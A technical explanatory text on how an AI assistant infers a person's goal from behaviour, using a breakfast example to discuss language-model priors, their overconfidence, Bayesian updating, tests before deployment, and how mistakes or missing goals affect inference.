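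### The same guess can be firm or fragile

Suppose two language models assign the same probabilities to every goal, including 0.90 to coffee. With explicit updating, both end up with the same posterior, because the same prior and likelihood always produce the same result. If the models do their own updating, one might switch its guess from coffee to soup after three actions and the other after fifteen.

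Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this kind of difference with coin tosses. If someone starts with no opinion about a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses, the probability they should give to heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss. One more head raises that probability to 0.60 after two tosses but only to 0.51 after 40. Li and colleagues define a prediction's weight as the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal observer, 64 past tosses have a weight of 64, whether they are listed one by one or given as totals.

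They showed 64 tosses to nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, then added 16 new tosses and calculated how much weight each model gave the first 64 from how far its estimate moved. Depending on the model and the question, the 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when listed in full and 9 to 151 when summarized. The largest models came no closer to the correct weight of 64 than the smallest.

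This is a problem for an assistant with a memory, which after two weeks may replace its log of the person's breakfasts with a summary like "made soup on 12 of 14 mornings". The summary might make the assistant slower or quicker to revise its guess about the person's goal than the full log would, and no single correction works for every model.

The wording of the prior also matters. In one version of the test, Li and colleagues told six of the models to assume a particular probability of heads, then asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. No amount of contrary evidence changed their answers. When the prompt instead presented the probability as a source's report, five of the six revised it, giving the report as much weight as 11 to 288 observations. A designer who writes "assume the user wants coffee" in a prompt may therefore create a prior that nothing the user does can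 change, while "most people here want coffee" would probably let the model revise its guess.

Models weighted the evidence more accurately when they reasoned before answering. In the three open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested this way, the models wrote out the old counts and added the new ones, and they then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a summary or a list. Among recent proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. So the better current models can keep count of evidence in a simple case. But coin tosses involve no commonsense expectation, so this doesn't show that the same models would abandon the guess of coffee at the right time.

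*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains the model to keep this kind of written record. In its film task, the model learns to write its estimate of how much the user cares about each of eight features, then the utility of every candidate film, and to recommend the film with the highest utility. A designer can inspect those numbers, which is an advantage over ordinary in-context updating. But the model still produces the posterior itself, so the designer has no separate prior to temper.

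It is unknown whether Bayesian training gives a model's beliefs the right weight. Li and colleagues suggest comparing two models that reach the same prediction through different kinds of fine-tuning, to see whether they revise it at the same rate, but leave the comparison to future work.

### The label-swap test

A designer who wants to use in-context updating can test the assistant for this fault by holding the person's behaviour fixed, changing the names of the goals, and counting the actions until the assistant changes course.

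Suppose the test kitchen has numbered drawers, so that the actions don't suggest a dish. The prompt explains that people open drawer three 60% of the time if they want soup and 20% of the time if they want anything else. The tester asks the assistant for the probability it assigns to each dish before any drawer opens, then adds one opening of drawer three at a time and notes when soup becomes the most probable. The tester then swaps the names so that drawer three goes with toast, and repeats the test.

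If the assistant's initial probabilities match prior A or prior B, Bayes' rule gives the number of openings each name should need.

| Goal linked to drawer three | Openings needed, prior A | Openings needed, prior B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Porridge | 3 | 5 |
| Toast | 4 | 6 |
| Soup | 5 | 9 |

The rows can reasonably differ, since an unlikely goal should need more evidence. But if the assistant's count is well above the one in the table, it is giving the evidence too little weight. For example, soup might take fifteen openings under prior A instead of five.

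A useful second version of the test replaces all four names with arbitrary codes like "goal K7". The assistant then has no reason to favour any goal, so one opening should be enough. An assistant that passes with codes but needs fifteen openings for soup has trouble with evidence that contradicts its expectations. If it also needs many openings with codes, it weighs evidence badly in general, as OLMo seemed to do in the clothing task.

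The tester can also keep the names and change the description of the user. In a similar test, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of models that take spoken requests with and without a written label for the speaker's age or gender. The labels helped the models tailor their responses when the task asked for that, but also made the responses more stereotyped when it didn't. In the kitchen, some descriptions ought to change the expected number of openings. Soup is more likely at noon than at seven in the morning, for example, so the tester should ask for the initial probabilities again under each description and recalculate that number.

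Each version needs many runs, with the order of the goals shuffled, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. The tester should record what the assistant does as well as what it answers, since direct questions did not reveal most of the stereotyping in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study. Giving the same openings once as a list and once as a total would also help catch the differences that Li and colleagues found. If the counts stay close to the calculated ones throughout, in-context updating is probably safe for that task. If soup takes far longer than it should, the designer should move the updating into a separate calculation, where the prior can be corrected.

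## Checking the prior against real people

A separate calculation lets the designer correct the prior, but only after learning how wrong it is. Before deployment, the designer can check by recording what a sample of people want and comparing it with the language model's probabilities. The main evidence on such comparisons comes from choice surveys, in which people pick one of a few described options, such as a train or a car journey. The priors in these studies cover preferences, such as how much someone would pay to save an hour, rather than goals.

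Choice models commonly use the same softmax likelihood as the kitchen assistant, so a confident wrong prior is slow to correct in both. The effect sizes don't carry over from choices to goals, because picking a train is a finished decision, while taking out the stock is only one step towards a meal.

### Hit rate and log-loss

Suppose a designer records 200 people's breakfasts, one morning each.

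| Goal | People who wanted it | Number expected under prior A | Number expected under prior B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 150 | 180 | 198 |
| Porridge | 30 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Toast | 12 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Soup | 8 | 2 | 0.02 |

Both priors rank coffee first for everyone, so both have a hit rate of 75%. To tell them apart, the designer needs a score that depends on the probabilities. The usual choice is log-loss, which is −ln(the probability the prior gave to what the person wanted), averaged over people. Lower is better, and a prior that gives the four goals equal probability always scores ln 4, or 1.39.

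Prior A scores 0.90 and prior B scores 1.47. By this measure, prior B is therefore worse than no information, even though its top guess is right three times as often as a random one. Its higher probability on coffee improves its score only slightly for the coffee drinkers and worsens it greatly for the other 50 people.

Log-loss also shows roughly how many actions a person must take before the model's guess gives way. Someone who wants soup adds 4.6 to the log-loss under prior A and needs five soup-like actions. Under prior B, she adds 9.2 and needs nine.

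### What a language model's prior is worth

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared a language model's priors with real people's choices on seven datasets, using 100 test users from each. Six of the datasets come from surveys about hypothetical options, and the seventh records trips that people in London took.

Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model, Qwen3-32B, to estimate trade-offs it could reason about, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. An answer of 60 francs means that a minute matters as much as a franc. Their method converts these answers into weights on factors such as time and cost, and centres a bell-shaped prior on those weights. The researchers set the width of the prior themselves. A Bayesian calculation then updates the prior after every choice.

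The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it had seen the person choose anything.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Language model predicting directly | Prior fitted to other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26 | 63 | 57 | 70 |
| London trips | 22 | 62 | 44 | 78 |
| Cars, US | 34 | 52 | 48 | 64 |
| Cars, China | 36 | 44 | 42 | 50 |
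| Electric or petrol car, US | 49 | 54 | 49 | 66 |
| Beer | 35 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| Credit cards | 51 | 63 | 56 | 75 |

The language model's prior beat the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swiss travel and London trips, are slightly inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would have scored about 35% and 25% respectively.

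The advantage often disappeared quickly. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior was just as accurate after one observed choice, although its log-loss was still worse. On Chinese cars, the advantage shrank to 1 to 3 points. It lasted on the other three datasets, where it was still 2 to 4 points at the last choice that every user reached.

So a good guess matters most before the person has done anything. These priors also gave way easily because Arcanjo and colleagues had made them wide enough for a few choices to move, but Prior A is much firmer.

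What happened to prior B also happened with real people, in the data on Chinese car buyers. The language model's prior was 7 points more accurate than the uninformed one, but its log-loss was worse, at 1.15 against 1.10. With only 100 people, that difference in log-loss could easily be due to chance.

The "predicting directly" column shows in-context updating, where the same model saw the same facts about the user and, later, the same choices. Predicting directly was never significantly more accurate than the explicit method, and as choices accumulated, it fell up to 17 points behind on four of the datasets. This supports moving the updating into a separate calculation, at least for a model of this size with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, as it was here. A stronger model that reasons first might close the gap.

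Arcanjo and colleagues compared the language model's prior with behavior-only priors, which they fitted to other people's choices without a language model. They increased the number of people surveyed until the behavior-only prior did better. Measured by log-loss, this took about 6 people for Chinese cars and 38 for beer, with the other datasets in between. Measured by accuracy, it took at most about 6 people for every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65 but very uncertain.

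A designer who can record a few dozen breakfasts may therefore get a better prior from them than from the language model. Rare goals are the exception. If one person in a hundred wants soup, there is a two-in-three chance that a sample of 40 will include no one who does.

Most of the prior's value came from the model's knowledge of the task, not of the person. Adding details about the user, including whether they had a driving licence, a household car and a free travel pass, raised accuracy on London trips from 47% to 62%. The extra details lowered accuracy on four datasets, but the drop was statistically significant only for credit cards, where the details were age, gender and income. Telling a kitchen assistant's model that someone owns no coffee machine would probably help more than telling it their age.

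### Stated confidence is usually too high

Arcanjo and colleagues set the width of the prior by hand because the language model's own statements of uncertainty worked badly. For Swiss travel choices, they asked the model for a plausible range around each answer and built a prior from those ranges. Observing six choices lowered that prior's log-loss only from 0.88 to 0.84, compared with a drop from 0.85 to 0.62 for the hand-set prior. The stated ranges had to be about 16 times as wide before the prior built from them learned as fast as the hand-set one.

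They also tried asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers to measure uncertainty. First guesses were more accurate (70% instead of 63%), but the prior then hardly changed in response to people's choices, and its log-loss after six choices was 0.77. Repeated answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, so their spread is a poor measure of how much people differ. If a model answers "coffee" ten times out of ten, that is no reason to give coffee a probability near 1.

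Other researchers have found the same overconfidence when models answer questions about populations. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort made no consistent difference. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

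Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. This method takes questions with known answers, finds how much wider the intervals must be to contain 95% of those answers, and widens new intervals by the same factor. They report a factor of 2 to 5, but by their formula it is 4 to 10, because the multiplier applies to each side of the estimate. The correction needs at least 15 known answers for each combination of model and topic, so it can't replace data from real people.

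In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), a model estimated how strongly pairs of variables correlate, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 49% of the time. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of 2,096 cases, which looks more like a default than a separate judgement about each case. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that several models give intervals that are too narrow, and *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) finds the same in small regressions.

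Models aren't always overconfident, however. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested their priors on 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health. The models were overconfident about finance and health and underconfident about jobs, so a correction that works in one domain may be wrong in another. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. On average, the priors were about as informative as five samples from the real data, and combining them with data usually gave better estimates than starting from a flat prior.

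Asking the model which of its priors to trust can't replace a check either. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) had three models each propose a confident prior and a cautious one for the causes of heart disease. All three models got the direction of every effect right and preferred their confident prior, but Claude's and Gemini's cautious priors agreed better with the data. ChatGPT's cautious prior was so vague that it did worse than its confident one.

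A goal prior can put too much probability on one goal, just as an interval estimate can be too narrow. A designer can detect this by comparing the stated probability with how often people have that goal.

### Scattered and systematic errors

The harm a wrong prior does depends on whether its errors point in the same direction. Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, had a language model simulate the choices of invented people and used those choices to train a recommender before it made suggestions to real users. The recommender was a contextual bandit, a program that suggests an option and adjusts based on whether the suggestion was right. Training on the simulated choices cut its early mistakes by 14% to 20%.

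In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong the simulated choices could be before they made recommendations worse. They used surveys of Americans about COVID-19 vaccines, immigration and holiday destinations. On the vaccine survey, where GPT-4o's choices were fairly close to people's, they reversed a growing share of the simulated answers. The table shows the reduction in wrong recommendations compared with a recommender that starts with no data. Negative numbers mean more mistakes.

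| Simulated answers reversed | 1,000 simulated answers | 10,000 simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

The benefit remained when Bayley and colleagues reversed 30% of the answers, nearly disappeared at 40%, and turned into harm from 50%. When they replaced answers with random ones instead, performance declined gradually and never became consistently worse than starting from nothing, even with 70% replaced.

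Arithmetic explains part of that contrast. With two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers reverses only about 35% of them. Judging by the table, reversing 35% directly should do no harm either. Random reversals are also scattered errors as long as correct answers outnumber them. Beyond 50%, the wrong answers are the majority, and the recommender learns the opposite of what people want.

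The clearer example of systematic error came from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, without any added noise. Its simulated choices of holiday destinations differed consistently from people's, and training on them led to 1.4% to 2.5% more mistakes than starting from nothing. The effect is small, and with 10,000 simulated answers the margin of error just reaches zero. But GPT-4o's simulated choices reduced mistakes by 3.8% on the same survey with the same number of answers, so a designer can't assume that a method that works with one model will work with another.

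Bayley and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call the prior error:

B₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)]

Here θ₀ is the set of preference weights learned from the simulated answers, θ* is the set that describes real people, and A₀ measures how much simulated data supports θ₀. A recommender that starts without the simulated data has a prior error equal to the size of θ*. If using the data makes the prior error smaller, it also lowers the bound on the number of mistakes. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prior that fails it may still help.

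With a single weight, B₀ is roughly the gap between the simulated and real weights times the square root of the number of simulated answers. If the gap is 0.1, a thousand answers give a prior error of about 3.2, and ten thousand give 10. More data would shrink a gap caused by random errors, which would offset this growth. But a systematic gap stays at 0.1 however many answers the model produces, so more answers give the same mistake more weight, and the harm in the lower rows of the table grows. Even at 50%, where the answers are pure noise, 10,000 of them give the recommender a strong prior that nothing about a vaccine matters to people.

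In an example from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), a researcher estimates the average answer to a yes-or-no survey question from respondents simulated by a language model. With 18 or more simulated respondents, the confidence interval becomes so narrow that it misses the real average.

Bayley and colleagues estimated the prior error for four language models on each survey. On all three surveys, ranking the models by prior error gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much they helped. But the values can't be compared between surveys. Qwen 3 helped on the vaccine survey with an error of 62 and did harm on the travel survey with an error of only 29. A designer can use the measure to choose between models for a task, but it provides no general cutoff, and calculating it requires data on real people's choices.

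In the kitchen example, averaging the language model's answers to many wordings of the question would reduce scattered errors, but it wouldn't help if every wording led the model to guess coffee too often. When Arcanjo and colleagues averaged eight answers per user and kept the prior's width the same, log-loss got slightly worse, so most of the error in their priors was probably systematic.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

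A prior can match a population well and still be little help in telling one person from another. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the real answer, with 1 as a perfect score.

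| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model five hundred of a person's answers raised its accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no personal information. The correlation, which measures how well the predictions distinguish one person from another, improved more but stayed low. On 154 of 164 questions, the predictions varied less than people's real answers did. On average, they were also closer to the model's predictions without personal information than to the person's real answers. Peng and colleagues describe the model's default answer as a prior that keeps too much weight. The person who wants soup has the same problem with an in-context assistant, even after it has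 watched her for weeks.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) give another example of how poorly an average can describe individuals. They ranked language models by each user's preferences and compared each ranking with the one for all users combined. The average correlation was 0.04 by one standard method and 0.43 by another.

It is less clear whether language models do worse for people from uncommon groups. Peng and colleagues found lower accuracy for people with less education and lower incomes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a model's errors grew as groups became more specific and less common. But surveys include few people from rare groups, so the human averages for those groups are unreliable. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found the highest raw error for rare combinations like Republican atheists,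 but the difference disappeared after correcting for sampling noise.

These studies define "unusual" by demographics, but a user with an idiosyncratic goal may be ordinary in every other way. The prior is by definition worse than average for her, and grouping people by age or income won't necessarily reveal this.

### A check before deployment

The designer should settle on the language model's probabilities before looking at the sample, using the exact prompt the assistant will use. For each person, the designer records the actions and then asks what the person was making. Guessing the goal from the actions instead would build the assistant's own assumptions into the answers.

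The designer next compares stated confidence with the hit rate. In the sample of 200, prior A gave coffee 0.90, but 75% of people wanted it. If 0.90 were correct, chance would rarely move the sample figure by more than about 4 points, so prior A is overconfident, and prior B even more so. If the probabilities change with the time of day or the person, the designer can group the mornings by stated confidence and compare within each group.

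A small sample tests common goals better than rare ones. Eight soup drinkers in 200 suggests a true rate between about 2% and 8%, which is above the 1% in prior A. Under prior B, there would be only a 2% chance of finding even one soup drinker in the sample. But if nobody had wanted soup, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, so that result would not have confirmed either prior.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tested simulated survey respondents, recommends comparing the language model with simple methods that don't use one, and reporting accuracy for individuals separately from accuracy for the group. It also warns against assuming that a larger model is safer, since the largest models it tested stereotyped at least as much as a small one. In the breakfast example, one simple method is to count what other people wanted. Suppose the designer had earlier recorded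 40 other people, of whom 30 wanted coffee, six porridge, two toast and two soup. Adding one to each count, so that no goal gets zero, and dividing by the new total gives a prior with a log-loss of 0.81 on the 200 people, which is better than prior A's 0.90.

The designer should then report results for unusual users separately. The designer has to define who counts as unusual before seeing the results, for example everyone whose goal had a prior probability below 0.05. Under prior A, that means the 20 people who wanted toast or soup. They make up 10% of the sample, but prior A gave those goals a combined probability of only 3%. Their average log-loss is 4.2, compared with 0.1 for the coffee drinkers, and the overall average of 0.90 hides this difference. The report should also include how many actions each unusual user took before the assistant settled on the right goal.

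Eight soup drinkers are too few for a reliable estimate of that delay. The designer can recruit more people with rare goals, as long as they are left out when calculating how common each goal is. The designer can also use their recordings to check the likelihood. If much less than 60% of a soup drinker's actions are soup-like, the assumed β is too high, and the prior does not cause all of the assistant's mistakes.

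The check applies only to the model the designer tested. Bayley and colleagues compared simulated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo in early 2025 with answers from the same product about nine months later. On the immigration survey, with 10,000 simulated answers, the earlier version reduced mistakes by 4% and the later one by almost nothing. A designer who gets the prior from a company's hosted model should therefore keep the recorded breakfasts and repeat the comparison after every update.

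## Finding out what the contradiction means

When the assistant expects coffee and the person in the kitchen takes out the stock, there are four likely explanations: she has an unusual goal, she made a mistake, she wants something that isn't on the assistant's list, or she changed her mind.

Weakening the model's prior helps mainly when the person's goal is unusual. It makes the guess worse if the person wants coffee and picked up the wrong carton, and it doesn't help if they are making risotto but risotto isn't among the goals the model is considering. The person's next few actions are the best guide to which explanation is right.

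| Explanation | Example | What she will probably do next |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual goal | She wants soup | Keep taking soup-like actions, about 60% of the time |
| Mistake | She wants coffee and picked up the stock instead of the milk | Put the stock back and go to the coffee machine |
| Goal not on the list | She is making risotto | Mix soup-like actions with others, like measuring rice, that suit no listed goal |
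| Changed goal | She wanted coffee until she noticed some leftover vegetables | Abandon the coffee and take soup-like actions from then on |

A person who has had an unusual goal all along and a person who has just switched to it can be expected to act the same way from now on, and only their past actions would differ. Suppose she takes five coffee-like actions before turning to soup. If the assistant assumes that goals never change, each of those five cancels a soup-like action, and under prior A soup becomes the most probable goal only at the tenth soup-like action. If the assistant instead allows a 3% chance after every action that she has switched to one of the other three goals, each equally likely, soup becomes the most probable goal at the fourth.

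Allowing for changes of mind also helps the assistant correct a wrong prior sooner. If she takes soup-like actions from the start, the assistant now abandons prior A's guess at the fourth action instead of the fifth, and prior B's at the fifth instead of the ninth. The result for prior B assumes that someone who gives up on coffee is as likely to turn to soup as to toast. If she picks her new goal according to prior B, the correction again takes nine actions. Allowing for changes of mind also keeps the assistant from ever becoming very sure of a person's goal, even when the person is typical. However often she fills the coffee machine, the probability that her next action will be aimed at coffee stays below 0.96.

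### What kind of mistake

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates three kinds of mistake. People can carry out an action they didn't intend, follow a plan they haven't thought through, or temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one. How long someone takes to correct a mistake helps to tell these apart. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys has probably just slipped, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably didn't think their plan through.

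In one experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one case the agent wanted "pear" but stacked "paer". The viewers recognised the goal as soon as all four letters were in the tower. An observer using the ordinary softmax favoured "reap", because "paer" is fewer moves from "reap" than from "pear". The model that included all three kinds of mistake gave "pear" more probability, as people did, and across all 16 cases its judgments correlated with theirs at 0.86.

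The softmax still did well when a planning mistake took only one or two steps to undo, since it could treat those steps as random slips. So a kitchen assistant probably doesn't need a detailed model of planning when someone picks up the wrong carton. Such a model is more useful for mistakes that last, such as grinding beans for a machine that turns out to be broken.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked viewers whether they had seen a mistake. In the block task, 70% noticed a mistake when there was one, but viewers correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer a goal despite a mistake they can't explain. An assistant might not need to identify the mistake either, as long as its likelihood function gives mistaken actions some probability.

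### How carelessness protects a wrong prior

Leaving room for mistakes has a cost when the prior is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person in the kitchen is careless this morning. If she is, each of her actions is soup-like with probability 0.4 whatever she wants, perhaps because the stock is at the front of the fridge. If she isn't, the usual 0.6 and 0.2 apply. The probability of n soup-like actions in a row is then

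for soup: 0.9 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.4ⁿ

for any other goal: 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.4ⁿ

Under prior A, coffee still leads soup by 0.59 to 0.35 after five soup-like actions. Soup takes the lead at the sixth, by 0.478 to 0.474. Under prior B, soup doesn't take the lead until the eighteenth.

| Soup-like actions, prior B | Probability she is careless | Probability of coffee | Probability of soup |
|---|---|---|---|
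| 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

After nine actions, when soup would otherwise have taken the lead, the assistant assigns a 95% probability to her being careless and 96% to her wanting coffee. It has practically ruled out that she is making coffee deliberately. The remaining explanations are that she wants coffee and is careless, or that she wants soup and is acting deliberately. Each new action favours the soup explanation by a ratio of only 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4), instead of 3.

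The delay comes from treating carelessness as a trait that lasts all morning. If each action has a separate 10% chance of being careless, the likelihood ratio falls only to 0.58 ÷ 0.22, or 2.6, and soup takes the lead at the fifth action under prior A and the tenth under prior B. A lasting trait causes a longer delay because the assistant has to accept it only once to explain every later action. The counts also depend on what careless people do, and are five and twelve if they choose at random among the three available actions.

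Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes this pattern in human beliefs generally. People rarely test a belief by itself, since every test also relies on supporting assumptions. When a prediction fails, the belief or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. Bayes' rule divides the blame according to how probable the belief and each assumption were beforehand.

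Let h be the main belief, a the supporting assumption, and d an observation that rules out both being true together but fits every other combination equally well. Then

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) ÷ (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

In the kitchen example, h is "she wants coffee" and a is "she is acting deliberately", which has a probability of 0.9. The observation lowers the probability of coffee from 0.5 to 0.09, from 0.90 to 0.47, or from 0.99 to only 0.91, depending on where it starts. The formula assumes the observation rules out h and a both being true. No single action in the kitchen rules anything out, but confidence has the same effect there.

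Gershman stresses that correct reasoning with a strong prior produces this resistance, even without wishful thinking. The resistance can also lead to the truth. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers blamed an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. An assistant that decides the person is careless is also keeping its original guess by assuming a cause it hasn't observed, and it may be right or wrong.

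Carelessness is a fairly weak excuse for keeping the first guess, because it predicts soup-like actions less well than wanting soup does. A more specific excuse protects the guess more. Suppose, ignoring carelessness, that there is a 1% chance that someone who wants a different breakfast is also preparing soup for lunch, in which case she takes soup-like actions 60% of the time. Under prior A, the first guess then holds until the seventh action. Under prior B, it never gives way, and the probability that she wants coffee stays above 0.98 however many soup-like actions she takes. A language model can easily generate such excuses, so a designer who lets it add them freely may make its first guess impossible to overturn.

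### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is more general. It describes a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

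"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In the kitchen, these would include the following:

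- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, for their own sake.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a sensible account of what someone wants can be matched by another, about equally complex, that reverses every want. The second account also assumes that the person chooses actions that work against those reversed wants, so it predicts the same behavior. The argument depends on measuring program length in a "reasonable" language, which nobody has precisely defined. Even so, a designer can't rely much on simplicity to tell an unusual goal from a mistake.

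Inferring a goal from behavior also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people want or how rational they are and can't come from observation alone. Setting β to 1.1 and putting the chance of carelessness at 10% are both normative assumptions. Goal inference can still work in practice. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share many of these assumptions.

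Language models might be able to use context to choose between explanations that fit a person's action equally well, because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people explain each other's behaviour. For example, a chess champion's weak move in a match for a large prize is almost certainly a mistake, but if he makes the same move against his young daughter, he may be trying to lose.

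This proposal has a weakness, because it relies on the model that guessed coffee to judge whether taking out the stock was a mistake. If the model underestimates how many people eat soup in the morning, it will probably also overestimate how many people take out stock by accident. That bias then affects the result twice, through the prior and through the likelihood. If it lowers the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5, it takes twelve soup-like actions to outweigh prior A and twenty-three to outweigh prior B.

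In Gelpí and colleagues' test with Alice, the woman on a work trip, one model writes 20 hypotheses about her preferences. At each step, the same model suggests six actions she might take and estimates how likely each is under every hypothesis. This method gave the highest probability to her true preferences, while the same model answering directly did not. So a language model can supply useful likelihoods, at least when it considers each hypothesis separately. It is less clear whether those likelihoods would stay accurate if the model were already confident in the wrong goal.

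A model could also make the opposite error. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models including GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they do. A model with that bias would treat too many real mistakes as evidence of unusual goals. For example, it might start making soup when someone who wants coffee picks up the wrong carton.

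A designer can reduce the double influence by estimating the likelihood from recordings of people whose goals are known. Without recordings, the designer can ask the model how often someone making soup takes out the stock, in a separate prompt that doesn't mention breakfast or the guess of coffee.

### Goals missing from the list

If she is making risotto and risotto isn't a candidate, its probability stays at zero whatever she does.

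The assistant can't detect this from the posterior probabilities, because they always add up to one. Suppose many actions are possible in the kitchen, and each thing she does has a probability of 0.05 if she wants soup and 0.02 if she wants anything else on the list. Soup explains her behaviour badly, but each action is still 2.5 times as likely if she wants soup as if she wants coffee. After ten such actions, starting from prior A, the assistant gives soup a probability of 99%.

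A designer could add a fifth candidate, "something else", under which every action is equally likely, but its probability would rise very slowly. Suppose she does each of the three actions in the kitchen example a third of the time, which fits none of the four goals well. If "something else" starts with a probability of 0.01, subtracted from coffee's, it would overtake coffee after about 30 actions.

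In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot infers β along with the person's goal. If a listed goal explains what the person does, it gets a high β. If every listed goal gets a low β, either the person is acting almost at random or the list is missing their actual goal.

They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list covered efficient movement, staying near the table, and staying away from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with a high β. When people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, an objective that was not on the list, the robot spread probability over all the listed objectives and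 gave each a very low β.

The method failed when a missing goal resembled a listed one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The method also struggled with a listed goal that people pursued in an unexpected way. Most people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore left the robot's inference uncertain, although all 12 together pointed to the right objective.

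Both patterns can occur in the kitchen. If she divides her actions equally among the stock, the cupboard and the coffee machine, the best-fitting β is 0 for all four goals, and the assistant should suspect that something is missing. But suppose she is making risotto, and the rice is in the cupboard with the oats. If half her actions involve the stock and half the cupboard, the best-fitting β is 0.69 for soup, porridge and toast. That is lower than the 1.1 of a typical soup maker, but the assistant could easily mistake it for ordinary untidiness.

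When β is low, the assistant should look for more candidate goals or ask her, rather than fall back on its prior. At β = 0, her actions carry no information about her goal, so the posterior equals the prior. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot following this posterior ignores the person and carries on as before, which they consider appropriate in some assistive tasks. They also suggest that a robot working closely with someone stop and ask. Their experiments with demonstrations used a uniform prior, so falling back on it did not favour any goal. In the kitchen, falling back on the prior means making coffee.

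### Adding and removing candidates

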